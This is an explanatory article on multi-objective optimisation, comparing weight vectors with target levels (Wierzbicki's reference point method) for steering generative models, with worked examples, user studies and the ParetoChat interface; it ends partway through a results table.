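# Steering generative models by target attribute levels or reference points instead of weight vectors

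## What it means to steer by weights and by targets

A generative model, such as a language model, can answer the same request in many ways. Steering the model means influencing which answer it produces. This is difficult because people usually want several qualities at once, and more of one often means less of another. For example, a user with a hard problem may want a reply that is both helpful and brief, but the most helpful reply tends to be long.

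Multi-objective optimisation is the branch of mathematics that studies conflicts of this kind, where each option is scored on more than one quality, called an objective. In their lecture notes *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, Emmerich and Deutz (2025) give the example of choosing how to travel, where speed, cost, environmental footprint and convenience rarely all favour the same option. Classical methods mostly use scalarization, which combines the scores into a single number that an ordinary optimisation algorithm can maximise.

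A user can express a preference between objectives in two ways. They can give a weight vector, a list of numbers for how much each objective counts, such as "helpfulness counts twice as much as brevity". Or they can give a target, also called a reference point, which lists the levels they want, such as "helpfulness 4, brevity 4". Engineers call the second approach inverse design. In an example from Emmerich and Deutz, a designer specifies the pressure profile that an airfoil should have in flight and then looks for a shape that produces it.

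A very small example shows that weights and targets lead to different outcomes, even though they can look like two ways of expressing the same preference.

### Four replies to one question

Suppose a model has four possible replies to a question, and a grader scores each from 0 to 10 on helpfulness and brevity, where higher is better. Reply A is a complete tutorial, B is an adequate paragraph, C is a single unhelpful word, and D is a padded version of B that only partly answers the question. The last three columns give each reply's weighted score when helpfulness carries 80, 50 or 20 per cent of the weight.

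| Reply | Helpfulness | Brevity | 80/20 | 50/50 | 20/80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

One outcome dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. B dominates D because it is better on both objectives, so no view about the relative worth of helpfulness and brevity could justify choosing D. Nothing dominates A, B or C. Moving from A to B, for example, gains four points of brevity but loses six of helpfulness, and a sensible person could want either reply. Outcomes that no available outcome dominates are Pareto-optimal, and together they form the Pareto front.

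Linear scalarization picks the point on the front with the highest weighted sum. Let w, between 0 and 1, be the weight on helpfulness and 1 − w the weight on brevity. Then A scores 10w, C scores 10 − 10w, D scores 2, and B scores 4w + 4(1 − w) = 4. The scores of A and C always add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more. B therefore scores at least one point below the highest score under every weighting and is never picked.

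As the helpfulness weight w rises from 0 to 1, the output switches abruptly from C to A at 0.5 and is never B. If a user says that helpfulness counts twice as much as brevity, w is two thirds, and the scores are about 6.7 for A, 4 for B and 3.3 for C. The user gets A, the tutorial, which has a brevity of zero even though the request gave brevity a third of the weight. With the target (4,4), the user gets B.

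Weights also depend on the units of measurement. In *ParetoChat*, a paper on a conversational interface to optimisation software, Ceyhan (2026) writes that people find weights hard to interpret because of scales, units and nonlinear trade-offs. If the grader had scored brevity out of 100, C would be at (0,100) and, with the same equal weights, would win outright instead of tying with A. A target would also have to be restated in the new units, as (4,40), but it would still select B.

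### Points that no weights select

A supported point is a Pareto-optimal outcome that has the highest weighted sum for at least one weight vector. A and C are supported. B is a non-supported point: it is Pareto-optimal, and no weight vector makes it the winner. (Some authors write "unsupported", and Bachtler (2026), in *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation*, warns that the literature contains several conflicting definitions of "supported".)

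Bachtler assigns each outcome the set of weights under which it is optimal. In the example, A is optimal for w from 0.5 to 1, C for w from 0 to 0.5, and B for no value of w. He also proves, under mild conditions, that the outcomes at the corners of the front together cover the whole range of weights. A user can therefore vary w as finely as they like and get a Pareto-optimal reply at every setting, with no empty result to suggest that B exists.

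A chart with helpfulness on one axis and brevity on the other shows why B never wins. All outcomes with the same weighted score lie on a straight line, and a higher score moves that line outward. The winner is the last outcome the line touches. The straight line from A to C passes through (5,5), and B lies inside it, so a line moving outward always passes B before it has passed both A and C. With scores of (6,6), B would lie outside the line from A to C and would win for every w between 0.4 and 0.6.

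Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*, gave a geometrical argument for the already well-known result that weighted sums find points from all parts of the front only if the front is convex. Their objectives are quantities to minimise, such as cost, so a convex front bulges towards the better outcomes. When the objectives are scores to maximise, a front that bulges towards the better outcomes is concave. Because papers therefore use different words for the same shape, "dent" is a safer term for a part of the front that sags away from the better outcomes, which no weights can reach.

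Das and Dennis also objected that evenly spaced weights produce unevenly spaced outcomes, even on fronts without dents, because the winning point is where the slope of the front matches the ratio of the weights. For example, suppose brevity equals 10 − h²/10 when helpfulness is h. Raising w from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 gives helpfulness levels of about 0, 0.6, 1.3, 2.1, 3.3, 5 and 7.5, and then 10 four times in a row. Raising w above two thirds has no effect, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 increases helpfulness by 2.5 points.

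*Multi-criteria Anomaly Detection using Pareto Depth Analysis* (Hsiao, Xu and colleagues, 2011) estimates how much of a Pareto front weighted sums miss when points are scattered at random. Hsiao and colleagues wanted to detect unusual data by several measures of dissimilarity at once, and needed to know what a weighted combination of the measures would overlook. For n points distributed uniformly in a unit square, the expected number of Pareto-optimal points was already known to grow like ln n. They proved that the expected number that weighted sums can find lies between ½ ln n and ⅚ ln n, up to a bounded constant, and in simulations the share was about 0.7. For a million points, ln n is about 14, so weighted sums can find roughly ten of about fourteen Pareto-optimal points.

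The square has no dent, so these misses come from chance alone. Hsiao and colleagues also studied regions whose edge has a dent. With two objectives, the expected number of Pareto-optimal points along the dented stretch grows with the square root of n, much faster than the logarithm, and once n is large enough, weighted sums miss all of them. A language model's replies are not uniform random points, so the figure of 0.7 does not predict results for them. But the theorem does show that non-supported points turn up in ordinary finite sets without any special cause.

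In problems with whole-number choices, such as which items to pack or which links to build, non-supported points may make up most of the front (*A simple and efficient dichotomic search algorithm*, 2019). Solvers for such problems with two objectives often work in two phases. They first run weighted sums to find the corner points, then use other methods to search the triangle between each pair of neighbouring corner points. The four-reply example has one triangle, with corners A, C and (0,0), and B is inside it. Mota, Paquete and Vanderpooten report in *Grouping Strategies on Two-Phase Methods for Bi-objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) that the second phase typically takes most of the computation.

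The same problem occurs in machine learning. In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) studied small linear networks that learn several prediction tasks through a shared layer, usually by minimising a weighted sum of the tasks' errors. With three tasks and a shared layer of width one, the achievable results form four curved surfaces, three of which meet in a valley. The meeting point is a Pareto-optimal, balanced compromise between the tasks, but again no weighting of the errors leads to it. Hu and colleagues note that the conflict disappears and any weighting works if the shared layer is at least as wide as the number of tasks, and that in several published experiments a well-tuned weighted sum matched or beat the specialised alternatives.

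### When only averages count

Suppose that instead of always giving one reply, the model chooses between replies at random and is scored only on its averages. If it gives A half the time and C half the time, it averages (5,5), which beats B on both objectives. B was Pareto-optimal among single replies, but this mixture dominates it. Replacing B with equal shares of A and C improves any mixture that includes it, so the new Pareto front is the straight segment from (10,0) to (0,10), without the dent. Hu and colleagues propose randomisation for this reason as a remedy for the gaps in their own problem. In reinforcement learning, where software learns a rule of behaviour (a policy) from rewards, a convexity theorem gives the same result for randomised policies in general.

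Whether averages are the right measure depends on who is using the model. A person who asks one question gets either a tutorial or a single word, with equal probability, and neither reply scores (5,5). An operator who pays for computing time over a million conversations may well care only about the average length. A single reader with balanced tastes would want B, but B is wasteful by the operator's measure. Any claim that a method reaches the whole front has to specify whether it means the front for individual replies or the front for averages.

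Averaging removes non-supported points but creates a different problem. Suppose the operator wants an average of (7,3), which requires choosing A 70 per cent of the time and C 30 per cent. At w = 0.5 this mixture scores 5, as do A and C alone and every other mixture of them. If w is slightly above 0.5, the best choice is always A, and if it is slightly below, always C. The point (7,3) is supported because it maximises a weighted sum, but only in a tie with the entire front. An algorithm given w = 0.5 may therefore return any point on the segment. The operator cannot specify the 70/30 mixture with weights, but can with the target (7,3).

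Bachtler proves that, in general, a supported point that is not a corner of the front is a mixture of corner points, and that it is optimal at exactly those weights at which all the corners in the mixture tie. In practice, small errors in measuring the scores can easily break these ties. If the grader overrates A by 0.1, to (10.1, 0), then at equal weights A scores 5.05 and C scores 5, so the best mixture chooses A every time.

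The two failures need different repairs. Among single replies, no weight vector selects B, so tuning the weights cannot produce it. Among mixtures, (7,3) has a weight vector, and a tie-breaking rule would be enough to recover it. The standard guarantee for weighted sums addresses only the first failure. As Mahapatra and Rajan (2021) state it in *Exact Pareto Optimal Search for Multi-Task Learning*, if the set of achievable outcomes is convex, every Pareto-optimal outcome is a solution for some weight vector. This holds for the mixtures of A and C, but it doesn't rule out other solutions for the same weight vector.

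### Two meanings of "direction"

Many methods let the user state a preference as a direction, such as (1,1) for an even balance or (3,1) for a lean towards helpfulness, but a direction can be used either as weights or as a ray from the origin. With (1,1) as weights, the goal is the highest sum of the two scores. Among the four replies, the lopsided A and C tie for best with 10 points each, against 8 for B. With (1,1) as a ray, the goal is an outcome with two equal scores, as far out along the ray as possible. B and D both lie on the ray, and B is the better choice because it is further out.

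Mahapatra and Rajan compared the two readings for neural networks that learn several tasks, using the same preference vectors as weights and as rays. Their test problem had two losses (measures of error to be minimised) and a front with a dent in it. Used as weights, the vectors led to no solution in the dented part of the front, whereas used as rays in the paper's new search algorithm, they led to a solution at every preference, including those in the dent. With losses, a task with three times the priority should end up with a third of the loss, so the preference (3,1) corresponds to the ray through (1/3, 1). With scores to maximise, as in the four-reply example, the ray runs through (3,1) itself.

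The readings coincide on some fronts. If the front is a quarter circle centred on the origin, the weights (3,1) select the point where helpfulness is three times brevity. On the straight front of mixtures, the readings differ. The weights (3,1) select A every time, at (10,0), while the ray selects (7.5, 2.5), which is A three times out of four. A user who gives a model a direction therefore cannot predict the result without knowing which reading its designers chose.

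A ray may also contain no available outcome. None of the four single replies has a helpfulness three times its brevity, so the ray (3,1) passes through none of them, just as no reply meets the target (6,6). Weights always select a reply, because some reply always has the highest weighted sum. A method that takes targets needs a rule for what to return when the target is out of reach. If it returns the closest match, it may do badly when the target is set too low. For the target (2,2), it would return D. Achievement functions, introduced by the Polish decision theorist Andrzej Wierzbicki, are scoring rules designed to handle targets that are out of reach or too low. Ceyhan notes that suitable ones can represent the whole front, including non-supported points, as long as the solver finds the exact optimum.

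## Wierzbicki's reference point method

Wierzbicki devised achievement functions for the reference point method around 1980. The method always returns a Pareto-optimal solution, whether the target is unattainable or too low. It draws on satisficing, a theory of how people make decisions, and on goal programming, a planning technique.

### Satisficing and goal programming

In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon argued that people seldom look for the best possible option. They learn from experience what they can hope for, set aspiration levels accordingly, and look for an option that meets them. According to the summary of the theory in *Reference Point Methods in Vector Optimization and Decision Support* (Wierzbicki, 1998), people get as close as they can to levels that are out of reach, and stop trying to improve once they have met levels that are within reach.

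Goal programming, which Abraham Charnes and William Cooper set out in a 1961 book, turns this behaviour into a calculation. The planner sets a goal for each objective, and the computer looks for the option that deviates least from the goals. *Aspiration/Reservation-Based Decision Support* (Ogryczak and Lahoda, 1992) describes the original version, in which each objective has two deviations, one for falling short of the goal and one for overshooting it. The computer minimises the sum of these deviations, each multiplied by a nonnegative weight.

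With the target (2,2) and equal weights, goal programming returns D, which has a total deviation of 0, even though B dominates it. B overshoots the target by two points on each objective, so its total deviation is 4. Setting the weights on overshooting to zero only partly fixes this, because B and D then tie at zero and goal programming may return either.

Even an unattainable target can lead goal programming to an outcome that is worse than another available one. Ogryczak and Lahoda give an example with two quantities to minimise, where the best compromises lie on the line from (1,2) to (2,1). The planner asks for (0,3), which is unattainable because the first quantity cannot fall below 1. The outcome (1,3) is optimal under every standard version of goal programming because it misses the first goal by as little as possible and hits the second exactly. But (1,2) is also available, with the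 same first value and a lower second one. Milan Zeleny's displaced ideal method of 1976 avoids such answers by accepting only targets that lie far enough beyond the available outcomes. Wierzbicki objects that goals lose their appeal if people may only set unrealistic ones.

### Coming close or better

Wierzbicki worked at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna, which needed tools for analysing environmental models. *A Mathematical Basis for Satisficing Decision Making* (Wierzbicki, 1980; journal version 1982) describes an ideal organisation in which a boss states aspiration levels and a staff works out plans. If the levels are out of reach, the staff proposes a plan that comes as close as possible. If they are only just within reach, it proposes a plan that matches them. If there is room to spare, it proposes a plan that exceeds them.

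Only the last case differs from Simon's theory. In the 1998 report, Wierzbicki jokes that a satisficing staff would at this point stop work and "start gossiping over drinks". He calls the behaviour of his ideal staff quasi-satisficing, and describes its aim as "coming close or better". A distance cannot fall below zero, so it gives no reason to go past a target that an option already meets, and the method needs a different kind of function.

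### The achievement function

Let a reply score h on helpfulness and b on brevity, and let the target be (u, v). The achievement function s is

s = min(S₁, S₂) + ε(S₁ + S₂), where S₁ = (h − u)/c₁ and S₂ = (b − v)/c₂.

S₁ is the scaled surplus on helpfulness, which is positive if the reply exceeds the target and negative if it falls short. S₂ is the same for brevity. The positive scaling factors c₁ and c₂ put the objectives on a common scale. The first term of s is the smaller surplus, so it depends only on the objective where the reply does worst relative to the target. The second term is the sum of the surpluses times ε, a small positive number such as 0.01. With more than two objectives, the minimum and the sum cover all of them. The method returns the reply with the highest s.

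The next table gives s for the four replies, with both scaling factors equal to 1 and ε equal to 0.01.

| Reply | Scores | Target (8,8) | Target (2,2) | Target (9,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10,0) | −8.06 | −1.94 | −1.00 |
| B | (4,4) | −4.08 | 2.04 | −5.02 |
| C | (0,10) | −8.06 | −1.94 | −9.00 |
| D | (2,2) | −6.12 | 0.00 | −7.06 |

No reply meets the target (8,8). B misses it by four points on each objective, while A and C each miss it by eight points on one, so the method returns B. A also exceeds the helpfulness target by two points, but a surplus on one objective does almost nothing to make up for a shortfall on another. For the target (2,2), D matches exactly and scores 0, but B exceeds both levels by two points, so the method returns B. For the target (9,1), A is one point short on brevity and B is five points short on helpfulness, so the method returns A.

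The sum matters when replies tie on their smallest surplus. Suppose the model has a fifth reply, E, which scores (4,3): it is as helpful as B but slightly longer. With the target (6,4), B and E both fall two points short on helpfulness, so the minimum alone cannot separate them. E is weakly Pareto-optimal, which means that no available reply beats it on every objective, although B dominates it. With the sum included, B scores −2.02 and E scores −2.03, so the method returns B. Wierzbicki warns that such ties are common in practice, particularly in linear and whole-number problems. He notes that a widely used optimisation toolbox offered the minimum without the sum, with no warning that the answers might be only weakly Pareto-optimal.

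All of this assumes that more is always better. A user who wants a reply of a particular length may not want a shorter one. For such cases Wierzbicki defines stabilised objectives, whose surplus is highest at the target level and falls on either side of it. If the user wanted both attributes as close to 2 as possible, D would be the right answer, and B would no longer dominate it because B's extra points would not be improvements.

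### What a target tells the method

The table's (8,8) and (2,2) columns differ by 6.12 in every row, so the two targets rank the replies identically. Barbati and Greco (2026), in *Preference-Based Estimation of Achievement Scalarising Function Parameters via Ordinal Regression*, prove the general rule that moving the target by the same scaled amount on every objective changes all the scores equally and so preserves the ranking. They credit this rule to work by Luque and colleagues in 2015.

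With equal scaling factors, only the gap between the two target levels affects which reply wins. B wins when the gap is less than about four points. With a larger gap, A wins if the helpfulness target is higher, and C wins if the brevity target is higher. A band of targets therefore leads to B, which no weighting selects. Raising both levels equally doesn't change the choice, so a user who asks for (8,8) to get a better reply than (2,2) would produce gets the same reply.

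The height does affect the winning score, and the sign of that score indicates whether the target is within reach. Wierzbicki shows in the 1980 paper that, without the small sum, the highest score is negative if the target is out of reach, zero if some outcome only just meets it, and positive if some outcome exceeds it on every objective. In the table, the winning scores are −4.08 for (8,8), 2.04 for (2,2) and −1 for (9,1). The small sum makes this test slightly inexact. For the target (5, 0.02), A falls 0.02 short on brevity, but its surplus of five points on helpfulness raises its score to about 0.03, which is positive despite the shortfall. The sign is useful because the method returns a reply whether or not the target is realistic, and the user can't tell which from the reply alone.

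If only averages count and the model can mix A and C at random, the same function also breaks the ties that weights leave. With the target (7,3), the mixture that chooses A 70 per cent of the time scores 0, and every other mixture falls short on one objective and scores below 0. With the target (8,8), the even mixture, which averages (5,5), scores highest.

### Why the guarantees hold

Every outcome the method returns is Pareto-optimal. Suppose it returned an outcome X although another available outcome Y dominated X. Y would be at least as good as X on every objective, so its smallest surplus would be at least as large. Y would also be strictly better on at least one objective, so its sum of surpluses would be larger. Y would therefore score higher than X, and the method would have returned Y instead. This holds for any target, reachable or not, and for a Pareto front of any shape.

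The harder claim is the converse, that every sensible compromise is the answer to some target. Take a Pareto-optimal outcome X and use X itself as the target. Its surpluses are all zero, so it scores 0, and another outcome Y can win only by scoring above 0. Because X is Pareto-optimal, Y must be worse on some objective. With two objectives, suppose Y loses l points on one and gains g on the other. Its score is −l + ε(g − l), which is positive only if g/l is greater than 1 + 1/ε. For ε = 0.01, Y would have to gain more than 101 points for every point it lost. If no available outcome offers that trade-off, X is the answer to its own target.

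Wierzbicki calls an outcome properly Pareto-optimal if the exchange ratios g/l have a finite upper limit. With a small enough ε, the method can reach any such outcome, including non-supported ones. Moving from B to A gains six points and loses four, a ratio of 1.5, and moving from B to C gives the same ratio. The method therefore returns B for the target (4,4) as long as 1 + 1/ε exceeds 1.5, or equivalently, ε is below 2. Above 2, the sum dominates the score, the function behaves like a weighted sum, and the method no longer returns B.

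On a chart of two attributes, outcomes with equal weighted scores lie on a straight line, which cannot reach into a dent in the trade-off curve. Outcomes with equal achievement scores lie on two lines that meet at slightly more than a right angle, and this corner fits into the dent.

In a finite list, every Pareto-optimal outcome is properly Pareto-optimal, because there are only finitely many trade-off ratios and each is finite. On a smooth front, the method can miss small segments at the ends. For example, if the front is a quarter circle from (10,0) to (0,10), giving up a tiny amount of helpfulness near (10,0) gains a much larger amount of brevity. With ε = 0.01, the method cannot reach outcomes at that end with brevity below about 0.1. Wierzbicki considers this a benefit, arguing that decision makers do not usually mind losing a small percentage on one objective if another improves considerably.

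For problems with whole-number decisions, Dujardin and Chadès (2016), in *Solving multi-objective optimization problems in conservation with the reference point method*, give an upper limit on ε that depends on the ranges of the objectives. With two scores that run from 0 to 10, the limit is 0.005. Ogryczak and Lahoda avoid choosing a value for ε by optimising the worst surplus first and using the sum only to break ties.

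### Do the scaling factors bring weights back?

One objection is that c₁ and c₂ are weights under another name. *A novel multi-stage multi-scenario multi-objective optimisation framework for adaptive robust decision-making* (Shavazipour and Stewart, 2023) calls the method generalised goal programming and describes the corresponding factors as "importance weighting" for deviations from the goals. The factors can change the answer. With the target (8,8), suppose c₁ stays at 1 and c₂ rises to 3, so that a missed point of brevity counts a third as much as a missed point of helpfulness. A then has a worst surplus of −2.67 and B of −4, so the method returns A. It switches from B to A when c₂ passes 2.

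The scaling factors can't be left out either. If the grader scores brevity out of 100, the replies become (10,0), (4,40), (0,100) and (2,20), and the target (8,8) becomes (8,80). Without scaling, B's shortfall of 40 on brevity is larger than C's shortfall of eight on helpfulness, so the method returns C. The usual remedy is to divide each surplus by the range of its objective, here 10 and 100, which makes B the answer again. Dujardin and Chadès calculate the range by optimising each objective separately. Wierzbicki prefers the range between the best and worst values on the Pareto front, although he admits that the worst value can be hard to compute with more than two objectives.

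Wierzbicki answered the objection early, in *The Use of Reference Objectives in Multiobjective Optimization*. He argued that any measurement requires a reasonable range, and that choosing one does not commit the user to a rate of exchange between objectives. A user who wants to know the weights a decision implies can usually calculate them afterwards.

The example of A and B shows that this reply is too strong for unreachable targets, where the ratio of the scaling factors does act as a rate of exchange. But scaling, unlike weighting, does not limit which outcomes the user can obtain. B is the answer to the target (4,4) under any scaling, provided ε is small enough, and the same holds for every other Pareto-optimal reply when its own attribute levels are the target. A user who gets the wrong answer because of a poor scale can correct it by moving the target, which is how people use the method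 in practice.

### Aspiration and reservation levels

Later versions let the user control the scale by giving two levels for each objective. The aspiration level a is what the user hopes for, and the reservation level r is the least they would accept. Ogryczak and Lahoda describe a simple formula, originally for costs. For a score x where larger is better, it becomes:

| Score x | Satisfaction |
|---|---|
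| Below r | γ(x − r)/(a − r) |
| From r to a | (x − r)/(a − r) |
| Above a | 1 + β(x − a)/(a − r) |

Satisfaction is 0 at the reservation level and 1 at the aspiration level. γ is greater than 1 to heavily penalize falling below the reservation level, and β is between 0 and 1 to give a small bonus for exceeding the aspiration level. The achievement function has the same form as before, but with satisfactions instead of surpluses. It adds the smallest satisfaction to a small multiple of their sum.

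Suppose the user hopes for (8,8), would accept (3,3), and γ is 2. B's satisfaction is 0.2 on both objectives. D's is −0.4 on both, and A and C each have −1.2 on their weaker objective, so the method returns B. A winning value between 0 and 1 means that the reply is acceptable on every objective but doesn't fulfill every hope. Now suppose the hopes stay the same, but the lowest acceptable levels are 6 for helpfulness and 1 for brevity. No reply meets both levels. A is one point below the reservation level for brevity, which gives it a satisfaction of −0.29 there, while B has −2 on helpfulness, so the method now returns A.

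The distance between the two levels replaces the scaling factor. In the second request, two points of helpfulness still count as much as seven points of brevity, but the user sets this exchange rate by giving levels for each quality, not an abstract weight. Ogryczak and Lahoda also prove a guarantee that weights lack. If any available outcome meets all the reservation levels, their version returns one that does, and if any meets all the aspiration levels, it returns one of those.

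### Optimising a function with a kink

When the smallest surplus switches from one objective to another, the achievement function has a kink, where its slope is undefined. The kink matters when an algorithm searches a large space by following slopes, as training algorithms for neural networks do. It does not make choosing from a list of finished replies harder, because that only requires calculating one score per reply.

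For linear problems, an exact reformulation avoids this. The programmer adds a variable z, requires it to be no larger than any of the scaled surpluses, and maximises z plus the small sum. Maximising pushes z up until it equals the smallest surplus, and every expression in the problem remains linear. Dujardin and Chadès applied this to managing two endangered species, sea otters and their prey, the northern abalone. Each year for 20 years, managers choose between four actions, such as introducing otters or enforcing the ban on abalone poaching. Earlier work had tried different weights in a weighted sum of the two species' numbers. With the new formulation, managers can state the numbers they want for each species.

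For nonlinear problems, Wierzbicki proposed a smooth substitute. Restated for scores to be maximised, it sums the squared differences from the target and subtracts p times the squared shortfalls. Any p above 1 guarantees a Pareto-optimal answer, but if p is small, that answer may miss a target that another option meets. With the target (2,2) and p = 2, A scores 60 because it exceeds the helpfulness target by eight points, even though it misses the brevity target. B meets both targets but scores only 8, and it wins only when p is greater than 15.

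## How people choose and revise a target

People rarely know which targets are realistic until they have seen some outcomes, so the reference point method works in rounds. The user states a target, looks at the Pareto-optimal outcome the method returns, and then either accepts it or changes the target.

### A session, round by round

A session usually opens with the range of each objective. The ideal point lists the best value that each objective can reach on its own. The nadir point lists the worst value that each objective takes among the Pareto-optimal outcomes. For the four replies in the running example, A (10,0), B (4,4), C (0,10) and D (2,2), the ideal point is (10,10) and the nadir point is (0,0).

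The nadir point is the harder of the two to compute. DESDEO, an open-source package of interactive methods that Ceyhan used for comparison, estimates it from a payoff table. It optimises each objective in turn, records how the others score at that optimum, and then takes the worst score for each objective. With three or more objectives this estimate can be wrong, and the user then sees a misleading range.

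The ranges do not show which combinations are possible, so the user finds out by requesting them. In the session below, the scaling factors are 1, and the last column gives the smallest surplus.

| Round | Target (helpfulness, brevity) | Reply returned | Smallest surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (8,8) | B (4,4) | −4 |
| 2 | (9,3) | A (10,0) | −3 |
| 3 | (6,3) | B (4,4) | −2 |

The user first asks for high helpfulness and high brevity, and gets B, the adequate paragraph. They decide helpfulness matters more, so they ask for (9,3) and get the full tutorial, which has no brevity. That is worse than they expected, so they lower the helpfulness target to 6, get B again, and accept it.

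By then the user has learned a good deal about the front without seeing it. The negative surplus in round 3 shows that no reply offers both a helpfulness of 6 and a brevity of 3. The size of the surplus shows how far the target has to come down. Leaving aside the small sum in the achievement function, the returned reply's largest shortfall on any level is as small as any reply can achieve. Lowering every level by that shortfall therefore puts the target just within reach, and any smaller equal cut leaves it out of reach. For example, lowering (8,8) by four gives (4,4), which B meets, and lowering (9,3) by three gives (6,0), which A meets.

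Some software shows several outcomes per round. With k objectives, DESDEO's version of the method returns up to k + 1 outcomes, one for the user's target and one for each copy of the target shifted along a single objective. If the target is (8,8) and the shift is five points upwards, the extra targets are (13,8) and (8,13). These return A and C, so the user would see all three Pareto-optimal replies in the first round.

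### Are levels easier to state than weights?

Dujardin and Chadès argue that weights mean nothing to the person who sets them, and that methods for converting them into meaningful quantities hide that person's real preferences. They also repeat the question of how much one objective must gain to make up for a loss on another, which they consider unanswerable in general. A user who sets a target avoids this question by stating the desired level of each objective in its own units.

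Some researchers have more recently questioned whether people find targets intuitive. Ceyhan repeats the view that aspiration levels are often easier to interpret than abstract weights, but also lists them among the inputs that people without training in optimisation can find unintuitive. Barbati and Greco say that asking users for a reference point burdens them, as asking for weights does.

Few experiments with people address how they choose and revise a target. *Designing empirical experiments to compare interactive multiobjective optimization methods* (2022) criticises older ones for not publishing their questions, which makes them impossible to repeat, and notes that in many papers an author played the user. In its own trial, 16 students and researchers played a Finnish policymaker balancing social, economic and environmental sustainability. Each used both the reference point method and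 NIMBUS, in random order. In NIMBUS, the user looks at a current outcome and states, for each objective, whether it should improve, improve up to a given level, stay as it is, worsen down to a given limit, or change freely. The questionnaires showed no statistically significant differences between the methods, but a trial of 16 people was likely to detect only a large difference.

In a later experiment at the University of Málaga, 164 economics and business students with an average age of 19 worked on a similar three-objective sustainability problem. Of these, 56 used the reference point method, 44 used NIMBUS, and 64 used E-NAUTILUS. In E-NAUTILUS the user starts from a poor outcome and repeatedly chooses between outcomes that improve every objective, so the user never has to give anything up.

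The reference point method did worst on several measures. On a seven-point scale, its users rated their satisfaction with their own performance at 4.79, against 5.21 for E-NAUTILUS and 5.49 for NIMBUS. They reported more effort than E-NAUTILUS users (4.60 against 3.84), although the NIMBUS group was the most frustrated. Only 7 of the 56 reference point users described the final outcome as similar to the one they had imagined at the start, compared with 17 of 44 for NIMBUS and 26 of 64 for E-NAUTILUS.

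This last result may be partly due to the method itself. People who write down a wish before seeing any outcome notice every way the answer falls short of it, while people who start from a poor outcome and improve on it see only gains. One reference point user explained the mismatch by saying that the situation they had imagined was not real, which suggests that they learned something unwelcome from the session.

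Each method in the experiment had its own session, so differences between the sessions could have affected the ratings, and all the ratings are the students' own. More importantly, none of the three methods asked for weights. The results suggest that students found targets harder to work with than the other two methods, but they can't show whether targets are easier than weights, a claim that still rests mainly on argument.

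### The pull of the starting point

Anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first value one sees, is a particular risk in interactive sessions because they need a starting point. In *The effects of anchoring in interactive multiple criteria decision making solution methods*, Buchanan and Corner (1997) tested for it on a continuous problem with three objectives. They compared free search with the Zionts–Wallenius method, which asks users to compare pairs of outcomes and infers weights from their answers. The starting point appeared to anchor people's final choices in the Zionts–Wallenius method, but the effect was not significant in free search. Buchanan and Corner suggested that the strength of anchoring depends on a method's structure. Free search may still cause some anchoring, because a nonsignificant result does not rule out an effect.

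Switching from targets to weights would not remove anchoring, because it also affects people who state weights directly. In *Anchoring bias in eliciting attribute weights and values in multi-attribute decision-making*, Rezaei found it among university students using SMART and Swing, two standard procedures for scoring the importance of each attribute.

In the reference point method, anchoring could hide outcomes from the user. DESDEO starts its sessions at the ideal point, which is (10,10) in the running example and leads to B. A user who wants more helpfulness might lower the brevity target in small steps to 9, then 8, then 7, and get B each time, because A wins only when the gap between the two target levels is at least about four points. The user could then conclude that B is the only option. Showing the answers to shifted targets alongside the main one reduces this risk.

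Ceyhan cites observations published by Pekka Korhonen and Jyrki Wallenius in 1997 that users of interactive methods often stop after a few rounds, return to discarded options, and make choices that depend on the path they took. In Málaga, about 36 per cent of the reference point users stopped before the fourth round.

### ParetoChat: turning talk into targets

Ceyhan built ParetoChat at the food delivery company Just Eat Takeaway for staff who know what they want from a plan but cannot express it in optimisation terms. The user types a request, and a language model translates it into instructions for an ordinary solver. Depending on the request, the instructions contain weights, a reference point, a strict order of priorities, or upper and lower limits on the objectives. The language model then presents the solver's plan and explains how it translated the request. If the plan has already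 appeared in the session, the system tries up to three times to find a different one.

Ceyhan illustrates this with a choice between 14 delivery plans that differ in cost and average delivery time. The user first asks for a balance, which the language model turns into equal weights, and gets a plan that costs 9,000 euros and averages 36 minutes. The user then asks for around 30 minutes. The model switches to a reference point, and the solver returns a plan at 25,000 euros and 34 minutes. When the user complains about the cost and asks for something in between, the model sets limits at the two earlier plans, and the solver finds one at 14,000 euros and 35 minutes.

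The second answer could mislead. ParetoChat told the user that it had searched for a delivery time as close as possible to 30 minutes, but the list contained a plan with exactly 30 minutes, at 100,000 euros. Ceyhan explains that the user had earlier shown an interest in balanced plans. A reference point needs a level for every objective, and the user had named only a delivery time. If the cost target was the previous plan's 9,000 euros, the 34-minute plan is the closer match. The solver divides each shortfall by the range of its objective, which is 96,000 euros for cost and 20 minutes for time. The largest shortfall is then 0.2 for the 34-minute plan and about 0.95, all on cost, for the 30-minute plan. Choosing the 34-minute plan is defensible, but a user who read the explanation could easily conclude that 30 minutes was impossible.

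For a larger test, Ceyhan replaced the human user with another language model agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran both this simulated user and ParetoChat. A formula the agent could not see defined its preferences, but it could submit any outcome and receive a score. It had at most 15 calls to the method under test to find the best-scoring outcome. The test used knapsack and set-partitioning problems. The knapsack problems, which involve choosing items to pack within a weight limit, had two, three or four objectives. The set-partitioning problems, which involve dividing elements into groups at the lowest cost, had two. The test compared ParetoChat with DESDEO's versions of the reference point method and NIMBUS.

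The hidden formula was either linear (a weighted sum of the objectives) or curved (a penalty on the squared distance from the ideal point). The table shows how many outcomes the agent evaluated, averaged over 30 runs, and in how many of those runs it found the best available outcome.

| Problem | Hidden formula | Reference point: evaluated | Reference point: best found | ParetoChat: evaluated | ParetoChat: best found |
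|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack, 2 objectives | Linear | 13.3 | 7 | 5.3 | 15 |
| Knapsack, 3 objectives | Linear | 18.1 | 7 | 6.1 | 1 |
| Knapsack, 4 objectives | Linear | 19.5 | 14 | 5.6 | 5 |
| Set partitioning | Linear | 9.5 | 19 | 5.6 | 20 |
| Knapsack, 2 objectives | Curved | 15.0 | 16 | 6.6 | 9 |
| Knapsack, 3 objectives | Curved | 25.0 | 4 | 6.6 | 1 |
| Knapsack, 4 objectives | Curved | 21.5 | 9 | 5.4 | 1 |
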